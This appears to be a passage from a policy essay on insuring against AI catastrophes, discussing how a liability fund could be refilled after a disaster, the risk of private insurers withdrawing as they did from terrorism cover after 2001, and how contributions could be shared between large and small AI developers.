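A narrower rule would fit the danger better. Developers could keep offering models that did not share the weakness, but they could not train or release more capable ones until the fund held a set amount again. This would give them a strong reason to refill it quickly. The public would still be exposed to existing models, so a regulator would need the power to suspend any that failed new safety tests.

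The government could also allow new models if a developer provided temporary cover of its own, such as a letter of credit for $2 billion. At 3 percent, that would cost $60 million a year. Developer A could pay this easily, but for Developer E it would be more than 1 percent of revenue. A temporary public guarantee would treat the two more equally, though taxpayers would carry the risk of letting development continue.

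### Would private insurers leave?

Even if the fund were refilled quickly, the losses below the level at which it starts to pay would be uninsured if insurers stopped covering the retention. Insurers pulled back from terrorism cover in this way after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before the attacks, most American commercial policies covered terrorism without a separate charge. Insurers paid the claims, but they could no longer judge how likely or how large the next attack would be.

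Aviation insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they would sharply cut liability cover for war and terrorism, and governments provided replacement cover. When many reinsurance contracts came up for renewal in January 2002, reinsurers excluded terrorism. Insurers that could no longer pass on the risk then excluded it too. Commercial property owners waited until the end of that year for the federal programme described earlier.

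AI cover has the same weakness. Most of it is silent, insurers have already filed the exclusions they would need, and most business policies last a year. After a catastrophe, insurers could remove much of the existing cover within twelve months.

Trout and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that insurers may overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. Nearly half the underwriters questioned at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed it adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported mature oversight of autonomous AI agents. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap may be smaller. Still, insurers who discover after a disaster that they have misjudged their customers are more likely to leave the market than to raise prices a little.

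Insurers stayed in the cyber market after the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, which gives some reason for optimism about AI cover. But those attacks cost American cyber insurers far less than they collected in premiums, while a $40 billion AI disaster could cost insurers many years of AI premiums. It would also surprise insurers that had never meant to cover AI.

If insurers left, each developer would have to pay the whole $1 billion retention itself. That is 1.25 percent of A's yearly revenue but 20 percent of E's. The fund could start paying at a lower level for small developers, but it would then need more money during its weakest years. It could instead require insurers to give a year's notice before cancelling their contracts. Premiums would rise because insurers could no longer leave quickly, but the fund would have time to make other arrangements.

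Trout and colleagues recommend settling the question before a disaster. They suggest that insurers exclude failures of the big model providers for now, because such failures could hit too many customers at once. They also suggest that regulators set a date for ending silent cover. This would open the gap in cover sooner, and some victims would lose protection they might otherwise have had. But governments and developers would know what a fund had to cover while they still had time to build it.

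### When small developers cannot afford the recovery

Raising the contribution rate to 2 percent would cost D and E a combined $400 million a year. Their share of the after-loss assessment would bring that to $700 million a year for the first five years. Both might close, sell themselves to a larger rival or move abroad. If they left and the rate stayed at 1 percent, A and B would contribute $1.4 billion a year. Repaying the $11.76 billion loan would then take about 11 years, and restoring the whole layer would take 17 years.

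A fund with two members barely shares risk. If A caused the next disaster and failed, B alone would owe the $12 billion assessment, a fifth of its yearly revenue. The lost income is a smaller problem, because A and B could replace it by paying 1.14 percent of revenue, and D's and E's customers might move to them anyway.

American deposit insurance has dealt with this by shifting costs towards large banks. Until 2011, banks with less than $10 billion in assets held about 20 percent of the industry's assets but paid about 30 percent of the contributions. The FDIC then changed the calculation, and their share of contributions fell to about 20 percent. When Congress raised the minimum reserve, it had large banks pay for the increase.

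The AI fund could likewise exempt each developer's first $10 billion of revenue from any extra charge after a disaster. The rate on revenue above that threshold would then have to be 1.28 percent to raise $1.6 billion, the same amount as an extra 1 percent on all developers' revenue.

| Developer | Extra charge at 1% on all revenue | Extra charge at 1.28% above $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A | $800 million | $896 million |
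| B | $600 million | $640 million |
| D | $150 million | $64 million |
| E | $50 million | Nothing |

A would pay 12 percent more, a modest increase that would keep two other companies in the fund. But the exemption would also cut D's extra bill by more than half, and D had weak safeguards in the earlier example. The exemption should depend on meeting the fund's safety conditions, even if that means losing a contributor. If D stayed in business without fixing its safeguards, it could cause a loss many times larger than anything it would ever pay into the fund.
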